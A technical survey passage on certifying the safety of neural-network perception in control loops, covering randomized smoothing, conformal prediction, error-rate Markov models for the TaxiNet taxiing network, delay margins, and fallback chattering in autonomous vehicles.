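Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, asked instead whether the aircraft could collide. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They divided the state space into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find the cells that could lead to one. When this did not prove safety, they made the cells smaller until they found encounters in which the original networks also allowed a collision.

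No one had shown that the open-loop properties together rule out collisions. A sequence of advisories can be bad even if each one is reasonable when it is given. For example, if a network alternates between "left" and "right" as the other aircraft approaches, the turns cancel out and the aircraft keeps flying straight.

### Training a classifier to keep a set invariant

One way to cover every step is to build forward invariance into the classifier's training. Poonawala and colleagues do this with a model of a loop that switches at the classifier's boundaries. Their model allows either label to occur within a distance Δ of a boundary.

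A function V describes the set of acceptable states. It is zero at the target state, grows linearly in each direction and equals 1 on the edge of the set. The set is invariant if V cannot increase at the edge under any motion the model allows. Since V and the modelled motions are linear within each region of the state space, this condition reduces to a finite list of inequalities. The training algorithm looks for boundaries that satisfy these inequalities and also label the training data correctly. This search is generally NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a heuristic that may fail to find a solution.

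Their example is a simulated quadrotor drone flying along a canyon. A laser scanner measures 200 distances, and a classifier uses them to choose between flying forward at 0.5 metres per second and turning left or right on the spot. The drone has to stay within half a metre of the canyon's centre line and keep its heading within 90 degrees of the canyon's direction.

All the labelled training states lie on the centre line. The label is "forward" if the drone faces along the canyon, and a turn back towards that direction if it faces 30 degrees to either side. A classifier trained only on these states learns boundaries that depend on the drone's heading but not on its offset from the centre line. If the boundary is at 15 degrees, a drone facing 10 degrees to the left keeps flying forward, drifts sideways at about 9 centimetres per second and is half a metre off centre within six seconds.

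The invariance condition rules this out. At the left edge of the permitted strip, the drone may fly forward only if doing so does not take it further left, so the classifier must output a right turn even for a small heading error to the left. The boundaries must therefore tilt, so that the label depends on both heading and offset. Both classifiers label the training states correctly, but in simulation the drone left the set with the first and stayed inside it with the second.

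The proof covers a classifier that takes the drone's true heading and offset as input. To get one that works from laser scans, Poonawala and colleagues used the first classifier to label 180 scans with known states, then trained a second classifier on them. The proof applies to the second only if its boundaries lie within Δ of the intended ones, and they don't report checking this. They say only that the method "appears to" make the set invariant. The same gap exists between correctness and conformance in a perception contract.

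Poonawala, Lauffer and Topcu (2019), in *Training Classifiers For Feedback Control*, earlier applied the conditions directly to the classifier of sensor measurements. Their method avoids the second training step but needs a linear classifier and a linear approximation of how measurements depend on the state. It also relaxes the conditions when no classifier can meet them, and a classifier that violates them has no guarantee.

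### Certifying actions or total reward

In reinforcement learning, a controller, called a policy, learns by trial and error to maximise the total reward over a run. A certificate can cover either the policy's individual actions or the total reward.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes a radius for each observation within which the smoothed policy's action stays the same. If every radius in a run is large enough to cover the attacker's perturbations, and nothing else in the run is random, the attacker cannot change the run. If even one radius is too small, this guarantee fails. The method can then search every sequence of actions that perturbations could cause to find the lowest total reward, but the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

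A bound on reward is a safety guarantee only if the reward measures safety. A policy with a high average reward may still crash occasionally. If the reward is 1 for a run without a crash and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a safe run.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the branching by smoothing the whole run. They add fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and limit the attacker's total budget B, the square root of the sum of the squared ℓ2 sizes of all the perturbations. If a run is safe with probability p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

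Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

With p = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and B = 0.5, this is 0.74. The guarantee allows the actions to change many times during such a run, so it doesn't require prediction invariance.

### Why an adaptive attacker needs a new proof

The formula resembles the one for a single image, and the single-image proof covers an attacker who chooses every perturbation in advance. The noise from all the steps can be treated as one long Gaussian vector, whose centre the attack moves by at most B, just as an attack on an image shifts its noisy copies.

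The proof fails if the attacker can react to earlier noise. Suppose noise in the first frame determines whether the car swerves or drives straight. The attacker can use the whole budget on the second frame if the car swerves, and save it if the car drives straight. The perturbation then depends on the earlier noise, so the shifted noise no longer follows a single Gaussian distribution with a fixed centre, but the standard proof compares only Gaussians that differ in their centres.

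Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves a related result with a short argument. It uses the ratio of a noise sequence's likelihood with the attack to its likelihood without it. At each step, the logarithm of this ratio changes by a normally distributed amount whose variance is the squared size of the perturbation divided by σ². The proof adds an imaginary last step that uses up the remaining budget. The total variance is then always (B/σ)², however the attacker divided the budget, so the ratio has the same distribution as under a fixed attack and gives the same bound.

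The argument holds only if the attacker commits to each perturbation before the noise for that step is drawn. An attacker who can see the current noise can choose a perturbation that cancels it.

A total budget suits an attacker who can alter a few frames, but not dirt on a lens, which affects every frame. A perturbation of size 0.5 in each of 500 frames has a total size of 0.5 × √500, or about 11.2. At σ = 0.5, that lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by more than 22, which leaves no useful guarantee. To stay within a total of 0.5, a perturbation of equal size in every frame can be only about 0.022 per frame.

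### Rejecting infeasible actions

Many controllers check a proposed action and reject it if it breaks a rule. Khilji and colleagues show that rejection can invalidate a smoothing certificate. Suppose a controller rejects 90% of its noisy proposals, and of the rest, 90% are "left" and 10% are "right". Using 0.9 and 0.1 in the standard formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the probability that a proposal is "left" and accepted is only 0.09, and the probability that it is "right" and accepted is 0.01. Using these values gives a radius of 0.49σ.

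The smaller radius is the valid one, because the smoothing proof bounds how fast the probability of a fixed event can change. That bound doesn't apply directly to a share of the surviving votes, which is a ratio of two such probabilities, and an attack can change both. Khilji and colleagues tested a published image classifier that rejects uncertain copies. They searched for attacks on 128 images and confirmed that for 12 of them the label changed within the radius computed from the shares.

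The larger radius is valid if the permitted proposals form a convex set, meaning that any point between two permitted proposals is also permitted. Steering angles within fixed limits form a convex set, but routes past either side of an obstacle do not.

### A certificate for a whole episode

In Khilji and colleagues' method, the controller proposes actions at each step by adding noise to its intended action, then checks them. If the check rejects every proposal, the controller uses a fallback. Khilji and colleagues directly estimate the probability that a whole run is safe, with every rejection included, so they don't have to divide by the share of proposals that pass the check.

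They tested three trained controllers in SafetyPointGoal2, a simulated task in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. A run counts as safe if the robot incurs no penalty for touching a hazard before it reaches the goal or 500 steps pass. They ran each controller from 256 starting positions, once with one proposal per step and once with four. The table shows the results with one proposal.

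| Controller | Safe runs | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Lower bound on the probability of safety | Largest attack certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 78 | 133 | 0.694 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 187 | 60 | 127 | 0.600 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 205 | 107 | 98 | 0.670 | 0.086 |

The last column gives the total change to the intended actions up to which the probability of a safe run stays above one half, with 99.9% confidence. One half is a weak level of safety, and even without an attack, 18% to 27% of runs incurred a penalty.

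Across all six tests, 714 of the 1,209 safe runs ended because time ran out. Only the third controller reached the goal in most of its safe runs. Like the classifier that always answers "centre" on a track without wind, a robot that never moved would also count as safe if it started away from every hazard. Khilji and colleagues first tried to certify that the robot reaches the goal without a penalty, but could not certify a probability of one half. After a pilot with 16 runs, they chose the easier event of a safe run, and they did not change that choice for the final test.

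The certificate covers changes to the intended action but not to the sensor data. To apply it to a camera attack, a designer would need to bound how much a perturbed image can change the intended action. The perturbation must also leave the safety check unaffected, which is unlikely if the check uses the same camera.

### Replacing the classifier by its error rates

A designer who is not concerned about attackers can calculate the probability of failure from the component's ordinary error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for TaxiNet, the taxiing network for which they also computed weakest assumptions.

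The analysis starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network, TaxiNet, gives each estimate in each true state. For example, of 1,972 images taken with the aircraft heading right, TaxiNet labelled 1,017 "right", 744 "straight" and 211 "left". The model replaces the camera and network with a random draw that gives these estimates with probabilities 0.516, 0.377 and 0.107 when the aircraft heads right. Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, this gives a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The model has five positions and three headings, and a standard program computes the probability of failure in under a tenth of a second.

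Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which checks whether activity inside the network matches patterns that accompanied large errors on earlier images. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard.

The table shows the network's accuracy with and without the guard. The failure probabilities follow from the error rates and the model printed in the paper. Each run starts with the aircraft on the centre line, heading straight, and fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

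| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Failure within 3 steps | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Failure within 10 steps | 18% | 9% |
| Failure within 30 steps | 48% | 28% |

The guard raises accuracy by only a few percentage points but roughly halves the risk of failure at each step, because it removes many of the most dangerous errors. When the aircraft is heading right, the share of estimates that have it heading left falls from 10.7% to 4.8%. That error can make the controller turn the aircraft further right. Even with the guard, the risk of failure is just over 1% per step, which grows to more than 25% within 30 steps.

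### What the error rates leave out

The model draws a new error at each step, independently of the previous one. Real images taken a moment apart look alike, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. The independence assumption matters most for the guard. If each image has a 17.9% chance of rejection and rejections are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if glare causes the first rejection, the next nine images may well fail too. In the model, the aircraft also doesn't move while the system takes new images.

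The error rates are estimates as well. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but could cover only three steps within a two-hour limit. Even for that, they had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway was labeled as being on the right, but the true rate of that error could still be about 0.75%. If it were, the chance that an aircraft on the far left and heading left drives off the taxiway at the next step would rise from about 1.6% to 2.4%.

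### Changing conditions

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. A single confusion matrix for all the images would not show this difference. They then built a separate Markov chain for each condition and combined the chains into 20-step scenarios.

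| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | Pooled images | 30.7% |

These figures assume at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the centre line and heading straight. The pooled model overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and greatly understates it in the dark. It treats the light as changing at random at every step, so a run of bad images is much rarer in the model than on a dark taxiway.

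Watson and colleagues also give a rule for an unknown sequence of scenarios, which is a statistical version of forward invariance. The designer looks for a condition on the system's possible states such that, if it holds when any scenario begins, the probability of failure during that scenario is at most ε and the surviving runs satisfy the condition again at the end. The probability of failure over k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

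The paper illustrates the condition with a system that has two working states. During one scenario, the system fails with probability 0.2 if it starts in the first state and 0.1 if it starts in the second. If the probability of starting in either state is at most 0.7, the risk of failure is at most 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.17 (the paper gives 0.15, which is too low). The surviving runs satisfy the condition again, so the rule bounds the risk over five scenarios at 61%. The exact risk for the worst starting point is 57%.

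For TaxiNet in constant bright light, the rule works with ε = 0.01, which gives a risk of failure of at most 9.6% over ten scenarios. If bright and dark scenarios can follow each other in any order, Watson and colleagues use ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 52% after two scenarios. Only a risk of zero gives a useful guarantee for runs of any length. They found zero risk for a simulated race car on straight sections of track if it started in a suitable position. On four left turns in a row, its risk was as high as 34% even if it was at least 90% likely to start in the middle of the track and facing straight ahead. The risk was as high as 80% if the car was likely to start on the right. With perfect perception, the controller completes every section safely if the car starts facing straight ahead.

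Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt", because the models are coarse. The comparisons are probably more reliable. A developer can learn from them that the network needs to perform better in the dark, or that the aircraft should stay off unlit taxiways, neither of which is clear from the network's average accuracy.

### Conformal prediction sets

A designer can use a confusion matrix to predict how often a system will fail, but it doesn't help the controller avoid a particular failure. Conformal prediction gives the controller a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The designer runs the classifier on calibration images with known labels and records the probability the classifier gives each true label. With 999 images and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest of these probabilities. For a new image,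 the set contains every label whose probability is at least the threshold. If the threshold is 0.12 and the classifier gives rain 0.70, snow 0.22 and sunny 0.08, the set is rain and snow.

The prediction set contains the true label at least 95% of the time if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one produces large sets. Unlike a robustness certificate, the guarantee covers the classifier's ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't cover attacks because attacked images come from a different distribution.

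This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over all images. If 4% of the images show snow, the sets could omit snow every time it is present and still be right 96% of the time. Class-conditional coverage requires 95% for each true label. The designer gets it by computing a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration images, so even the rarest class needs enough of them.

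Class-conditional coverage also matters because of feedback. A controller's mistakes take the plant to different states from those in the calibration data, so a marginal guarantee can fail even if the camera and the weather stay the same. If each class is one state of the plant, and images of a given state always come from the same distribution, class-conditional coverage does not depend on how often the plant visits each state.

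The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* allows an action only if it is safe for every state in such a set, so the action is safe whenever the set contains the true state. The paper applies the method to an aircraft that uses a perception network to taxi.

### Coverage over a whole run

A 95% guarantee at each step is weaker than a 95% guarantee over a whole run. By the union bound, the probability that at least one prediction set misses the true state is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. To keep that sum to 5% over 500 steps, each step can have an error probability of only 0.05/500 = 0.0001.

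If the errors were independent, the permitted error would be almost the same, 0.000103, so the union bound is close to exact in that case. It is stricter than necessary when errors come in clusters, because ten consecutive errors in the same patch of glare spoil only one run but are counted as if they could spoil ten.

A threshold can guarantee an error of 0.0001 for a class only if there are at least 9,999 calibration images of that class. With fewer, the set has to include the class every time. At thirty frames per second, 500 steps last only 17 seconds. An hour of driving has 108,000 frames and would need about 2.2 million calibration images per class. Lowering the permitted error also makes the sets larger, so a shield may find no action that is safe for every state in the set.

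For numerical predictions, a designer can reduce this conservatism by letting the error bound vary across the state space. A single bound must cover the region where perception is worst, so the verification assumes that error everywhere. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use a different bound in each region. In their case study, a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, the varying bounds gave a tighter safety guarantee than earlier methods.

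A designer can avoid the union bound by calibrating on whole runs. The designer records the largest error at any step of each calibration run and sets the threshold from these errors. A 95% guarantee for a complete run then needs as few as 19 calibration runs, however long they are. But the new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and that distribution depends on the controller. If the controller starts to use the new error bounds, it drives differently, visits different states and may meet larger errors. The designer would then have to record new runs with the changed controller and check that the old threshold still holds.

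## What stronger certificates cost in accuracy, delay and stability

A designer can strengthen a certificate by adding more smoothing noise, drawing more samples or allowing for larger errors. In a control loop, more noise makes the controller's input predictions less accurate, more samples delay them, and allowing for larger errors means the controller must account for a wider range of possible conditions.

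### Noise and accuracy

The radius of a smoothed classifier grows with the noise level σ only while the classifier can still recognize the noisy image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise at σ = 0.25 typically shifts each value by about 64 steps out of 255. At σ = 1.0, a typical shift is as large as the difference between black and white. Training on noisy images helps the network classify them, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* points out that this training lowers accuracy on clean images, and that the need for it rules out certifying most off-the-shelf networks as they are.

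Instead of retraining, one can clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects clean images, using several sizes of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model.

| Clean images | Unprocessed | Low noise, then denoised | High noise, then denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, small model | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
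| Classification accuracy, large model | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| Depth error, small model | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Depth error, large model | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Low noise barely degrades the predictions but gives little protection. One attack still reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%. High noise stopped all the attacks Belousov and colleagues tried, but both models lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the large model's depth error rose by 57%. A car that uses depth estimates to keep its distance would need a larger margin to allow for that error. Belousov and colleagues did not compute certificates. A majority vote over many noisy copies might recover some of the lost accuracy.

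*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) also reports certified accuracy for small networks with standard smoothing. At σ = 0.25, 70.9% of CIFAR-10 images were both correctly labelled and certified at some radius above zero. On two harder sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the shares were 34.8% and 28.0%, even with less noise (σ = 0.10). A road classifier with four labels has an easier task and should do better.

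*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (2025)* describes a method that denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote. On ImageNet, going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The paper attributes this to voting favouring whichever label is already most likely. For example, if each vote is correct with probability 0.8, a majority of five is correct with probability 0.94, and the certified radius grows from 0.84σ to 1.57σ. If each vote is correct with probability 0.4 and the rest all go to one wrong label, the majority is correct with probability only 0.32.

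More noise can therefore make a loop less safe even as the certified radii grow. Suppose no perturbation exceeds 0.3. At σ = 0.25, a classifier mislabels 2% of clean images and labels another 3% correctly but with a radius below 0.3, which leaves 95% correct and protected. At σ = 1.0, it mislabels 10% and only 1% are correct with too small a radius, which leaves 89%. Radii above 0.3 add no protection here, and the additional mistakes occur even when nothing perturbs the image. Some of those mistakes may be snowy roads labelled sunny with a large certified radius.

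The driving experiments of Yang and colleagues may show this effect. On Carla, instability under attack roughly doubled each time the noise doubled. If a frame that makes the controller unstable scores 200, as the unprotected system did, and a stable frame scores 0, then about 3%, 6% and 12.5% of frames were unstable at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On RobotCar, however, instability was lowest at the middle noise level, so some added noise did more good than harm there.

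No single noise level is best for every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image and a second to label it. The certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one within which the choice of noise cannot change and one within which the label cannot change. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was 20% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The certified radius also shrinks to zero near the decision boundaries of the network that chooses the noise, even if the label is the same on both sides.

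### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even a perfectly confident classifier cannot get an unlimited radius from a finite sample. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower confidence bound on that label's probability is the value p for which pⁿ = α, where α is the permitted chance of error. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table shows this ceiling for α = 0.001. Park and colleagues cite about 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies on an older graphics card, or 1.1 milliseconds per copy. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 30 metres per second.

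| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.82σ | 0.033 s | 1 m |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.11 s | 3.3 m |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.1 s | 33 m |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 11 s | 330 m |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 110 s | 3.3 km |

Only the first row is fast enough for a controller that needs a certificate for each frame at thirty frames per second. Newer hardware is faster, and Cullen and colleagues note that any number of processors can share the work, because each copy can be processed independently. A hundred such cards would finish the last row in 1.1 seconds, but a car has limited space and power for them.

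Taking fewer samples saves time but lowers accuracy, because certifying the same radius then requires more noise. A radius of 0.5 requires a σ of at least 0.20 with 1,000 samples and at least 0.61 with 30.

Most images don't reach the ceiling, because the classifier doesn't give all their noisy copies the same label. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing (2024)* considers a small on-board device that uses 100 copies and accepts a 1% chance of error. To certify a radius of 0.5, the classifier must give the top label to 81% of the copies, and the expected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 31.6%. These figures fit a noise level of 1.0, at which 69% would be enough if the top label's probability were known exactly.

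The chance of error also accumulates over a drive. Keeping the total chance of a false certificate to 0.1% over an hour's 108,000 frames requires an α of about 9 in a billion per frame. With 1,000 copies, this lowers the ceiling from 2.46σ to 2.09σ, a modest loss compared with that from using too few copies.

Some methods stop sampling as soon as they have enough evidence. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness (2024)* proposes such a procedure and explains that with fewer samples, the designer must accept more false certificates or more failures to certify robust images. Stopping early reduces the average time, but a controller with a fixed deadline has to allow for the slowest frames, which are usually those near a decision boundary. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Park and colleagues, two adaptive methods still used an average of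 5,883 and 7,281 copies out of a maximum of 10,000.

Park and colleagues avoid sampling during operation by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict the smoothed classifier's probabilities from the clean image. They measure how much the surrogate overestimates these probabilities on a calibration set and subtract a correction. A single evaluation of the surrogate then gives a label and a radius. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of standard sampling, although the main comparison used a confidence level of only 75%. The surrogate saved more computation than its preparation required after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or roughly half an hour to an hour of driving at thirty frames per second.

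Like conformal prediction sets, this method offers no guarantee for attacked images, which is a serious gap for a car. The certificate shows that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same around a clean image, but the car acts on the surrogate's label for the image it receives. An attacker could therefore fool the surrogate without changing the smoothed classifier's label. The car could close part of this gap by using the smoothed classifier's label instead, which takes far fewer samples to compute than a radius.

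### Delay inside the loop

The delay margin of a control loop is the longest additional delay it can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Consider a car whose controller sets the sideways speed to −K times the offset from the lane centre, where K is the gain. If the controller uses an offset measured D seconds ago, the car can reach the centre while the controller is still correcting for the old offset, so it overshoots. For this loop, the swings die out only if

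KD < π/2,

so the delay margin is π/(2K).

A higher gain also keeps the car closer to the centre in a crosswind. If the wind pushes the car sideways at 0.3 metres per second, the car settles 0.3/K metres from the centre. The table shows both effects, along with how many noisy copies the car could process, at 1.1 milliseconds each, if the designer set aside half the delay margin for sampling.

| Gain K (per second) | Offset in the crosswind | Delay margin | Copies in half the margin | Largest possible radius |
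|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 cm | 1.57 s | 710 | 2.3σ |
| 2 | 15 cm | 0.79 s | 360 | 2.1σ |
| 10 | 3 cm | 0.16 s | 71 | 1.3σ |

The controller designed by Yang and colleagues has the same trade-off. Its adaptive part applies corrections through a filter that removes rapid changes. A higher gain k lets faster corrections through, so the car follows its ideal path more closely, but the delay margin shrinks. The design calculation therefore puts an upper limit on k.

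When a wider stiffness range makes the tracking requirement stricter, the designer can raise the gain up to the limit set by delay. Beyond that limit, the car has to slow down. Because a higher gain reduces the loop's tolerance for delay, a certificate that widens the range can leave too little tolerance for the delay its own sampling adds.

The margin also shrinks if the road has more grip than the controller was designed for, because extra grip acts like a higher gain. If the car in the simple loop responds 3.3 times as strongly as expected, the margin for K = 2 falls from 0.79 to 0.24 seconds.

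The effect of a slow certificate on the loop depends on what the camera supplies. In Yang and colleagues' car, it supplies only the stiffness range, so a late label doesn't delay the steering response to a change in position. But the car may already be 33 metres into the snow when a certificate based on 1,000 copies arrives. If the camera also supplies the car's position, as in lane keeping with LaneNet, the whole delay enters the steering loop.

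Xu and colleagues conclude from similar trade-offs that the most accurate network is not necessarily the safest. They propose a controller that first acts on a quick estimate from a small network in the vehicle, then updates the action when a larger remote network returns a better one. A certified system could similarly start with a cautious action and speed up once the certificate arrives.

A constant delay is easier to compensate for. Xu and colleagues add the previous action to the state in their model, so the controller's design accounts for the time before a new action takes effect. A fixed number of samples suits this approach. With adaptive sampling, the system would have to hold early results until a fixed point in the cycle, which would lose most of the time saved.

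### Fallbacks and chattering

Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only thing a user can reliably act on. A fallback does this by slowing or stopping the car when certification fails. The resulting delay depends on how often certification fails and how long each fallback lasts.

Suppose that a car drives at 30 metres per second normally and 15 in fallback, that it changes speed instantly, that each fallback lasts five seconds, and that failures in different frames are independent. The first three failure rates below are the abstention rates that Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

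| Frames that fail | Average time to next failure | Time spent in fallback | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.28 s | 95% | 15.8 m/s |
| 4% | 0.83 s | 86% | 17.1 m/s |
| 1% | 3.3 s | 60% | 21.0 m/s |
| 0.1% | 33 s | 13% | 28.0 m/s |

In practice, failures tend to cluster. A 1% failure rate could mean 1,080 separate failures in an hour, which would disrupt the whole drive, or a single 36-second failure. A designer therefore needs to know the number and length of failure episodes as well as the overall rate.

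Switching formulas can also avoid some fallbacks without changing the classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing (2025)* notes that using the two highest probabilities instead of only the highest helps most at high noise levels, where the probabilities are more evenly spread.

If certification succeeds and fails in quick succession, the system may switch rapidly between normal and fallback modes, which is called chattering. Chattering makes the car brake and accelerate repeatedly, and can even destabilise a loop whose two modes are each stable. As a simplified example, let x be the car's offset and h its heading error, in suitable units. Each step changes (x, h) to (2h, 0) in normal mode and to (0, 2x) in fallback. Either mode brings both errors to zero within two steps if it stays on. But if the modes alternate, starting with normal mode, a heading error of 1 becomes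 an offset of 2, then a heading error of 4, then an offset of 8.

One remedy is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time the system must spend in a mode before switching again. A dwell time of two steps removes the instability in this example. It should apply only to the fallback, because forcing the car to stay in normal mode after a certificate fails would be dangerous. In a linear system with two stable modes, a long enough stay in one of them is sufficient for stability.

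The other common remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. Suppose the car needs a certified radius of 0.5 and successive frames have radii of 0.52, 0.48, 0.55, 0.49, 0.56, 0.47, 0.58 and 0.72. With a single threshold of 0.5, the car changes mode six times. If it enters fallback below 0.5 but leaves only above 0.7, it changes twice. Hysteresis does not weaken the guarantee, because the car still never drives normally with a radius below 0.5. However, it keeps the car in fallback for longer.

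### Conservatism

A guarantee can be conservative because it rejects safe predictions. For example, prediction invariance rejects a frame in which rain could be mistaken only for snow, even though that mistake is safe. A designer can measure this effect by simulating the rejected frames and counting how many would have led to a safe action.

A controller can also be conservative because it assumes worse conditions than it faces, as when a car drives on a wet road at the speed set for snow or uses one error bound for every position. The designer can estimate how much performance this loses by running the same controller with perfect perception and comparing the results.

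A third source is the safety analysis, which may include paths that the system can never follow. Xu and colleagues studied five car-control tasks that shared a processor able to run only two of them in each 20-millisecond period. One method bounded the effect of missed deadlines by repeatedly enclosing the possible states in a simple shape, which also contained unreachable states. At its initial setting, this method found no safe schedule. A statistical search produced a candidate, and an exact calculation of the resulting paths confirmed that it was safe. With a finer setting, the first method also found a safe schedule, but it took 394 times as long as the statistical search.

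In the extreme case, a system meets its constraints by doing nothing. A speed of zero always satisfies the limits set by Yang and colleagues, although their equations of motion divide by the speed and so don't describe a stationary car. The car stays in its lane, keeps its tracking error constant and is unaffected by attacks on the classifier, but it doesn't reach its destination and could cause a collision if it stopped on a motorway.

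Safety measures alone cannot expose this problem, so an evaluation should also report how much the system achieves:

- **Share of runs that finish the task.** This exposes a vehicle that stops for good, like the car that usually got stuck when Yun and Azizan used an ensemble.
- **Completion time.** This shows the cost of slowing down but, like the average that Miao and colleagues reported, covers only runs that finish.
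- **Speed.** This is available for unfinished runs too, but an average can hide repeated braking. The number of fallbacks per hour would reveal it.

### Relaxing constraints away from the boundary

Restricting the controller only when danger is near can reduce conservatism. Smaili and Berkane (2025) do this for control barrier functions in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*. An ordinary barrier filter requires the value of the barrier function h everywhere, even beyond sensor range, and can switch abruptly between the intended action and a corrected one. Smaili and Berkane note that it can also create unwanted resting points, where the correction cancels the controller's command toward the goal and the vehicle stops permanently.

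Smaili and Berkane's first filter multiplies the barrier condition by a factor that is 1 near the boundary and falls smoothly to 0 where h reaches a threshold δ. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change which actions satisfy it, so the full constraint applies as soon as h drops below δ. The action can jump at that point if the intended action violates the condition. Smaili and Berkane state that this control law is continuous, but that seems to require an extra assumption about the intended action.

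The second filter scales the correction itself, so it does take effect gradually. In the earlier lane example, h is 2.25 − s², where s is the offset in metres, and α is 1 per second. Let δ be 1 and let the controller try to move outward at 1 metre per second. With the scaling function that Smaili and Berkane suggest, the two filters allow these speeds:

| Offset | Ordinary barrier filter | Gradual filter |
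|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.63 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.4 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Both filters keep the car in its lane if they know its exact position and act immediately, but the gradual filter tolerates less delay. If the car holds the action chosen at 1.4 metres for half a second, it reaches 1.45 metres with the ordinary filter and 1.54 metres with the gradual one, which is outside the lane. The ordinary filter's stricter constraint further from the boundary provides a margin that a slow or inaccurate perception component may need.

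### The guarantees compared

The table compares the main types of guarantee by the plant knowledge they require, the protection they give if their assumptions hold, and their main drawback.

| Guarantee | What the designer must know about the plant | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction invariance | Nothing | The label, against bounded perturbations | Fails near every decision boundary |
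| Safe label sets and cost matrices | Which wrong labels the controller can tolerate | Against changes to a dangerous label | The list depends on the controller and ignores the current state |
| Groups of labels | Which labels can share an action | The group that contains the prediction | The controller must use an action that suits the whole group |
| Perception contract | A model of the controller and plant, and an invariant set | The system's state at every step | Conformance is hard to prove |
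| Weakest assumption, used as a monitor | A finite model that includes disturbances | A safety property over the whole run | Stops the system when estimates break the assumption |
| Certified interval for a number | A controller that accepts a range of values | The controller's performance for every value in the range | Lower speed as the range widens |
| Barrier function with an error margin | The dynamics and how fast they vary with the state | Forward invariance of the safe set | A large error may leave no permitted action |
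| Smoothing over a whole run | Nothing, if the designer can test complete runs | The probability of a safe run, against a limited total perturbation | Weak against perturbations in every frame |
| Model based on error rates | A finite model of the controller and plant | Gives a probability of failure without attacks | Depends on how errors are related over time |
| Conformal prediction sets with a shield | Which actions are safe in each state | Against ordinary errors, with a chosen probability | Needs many calibration images and may leave no permitted action |
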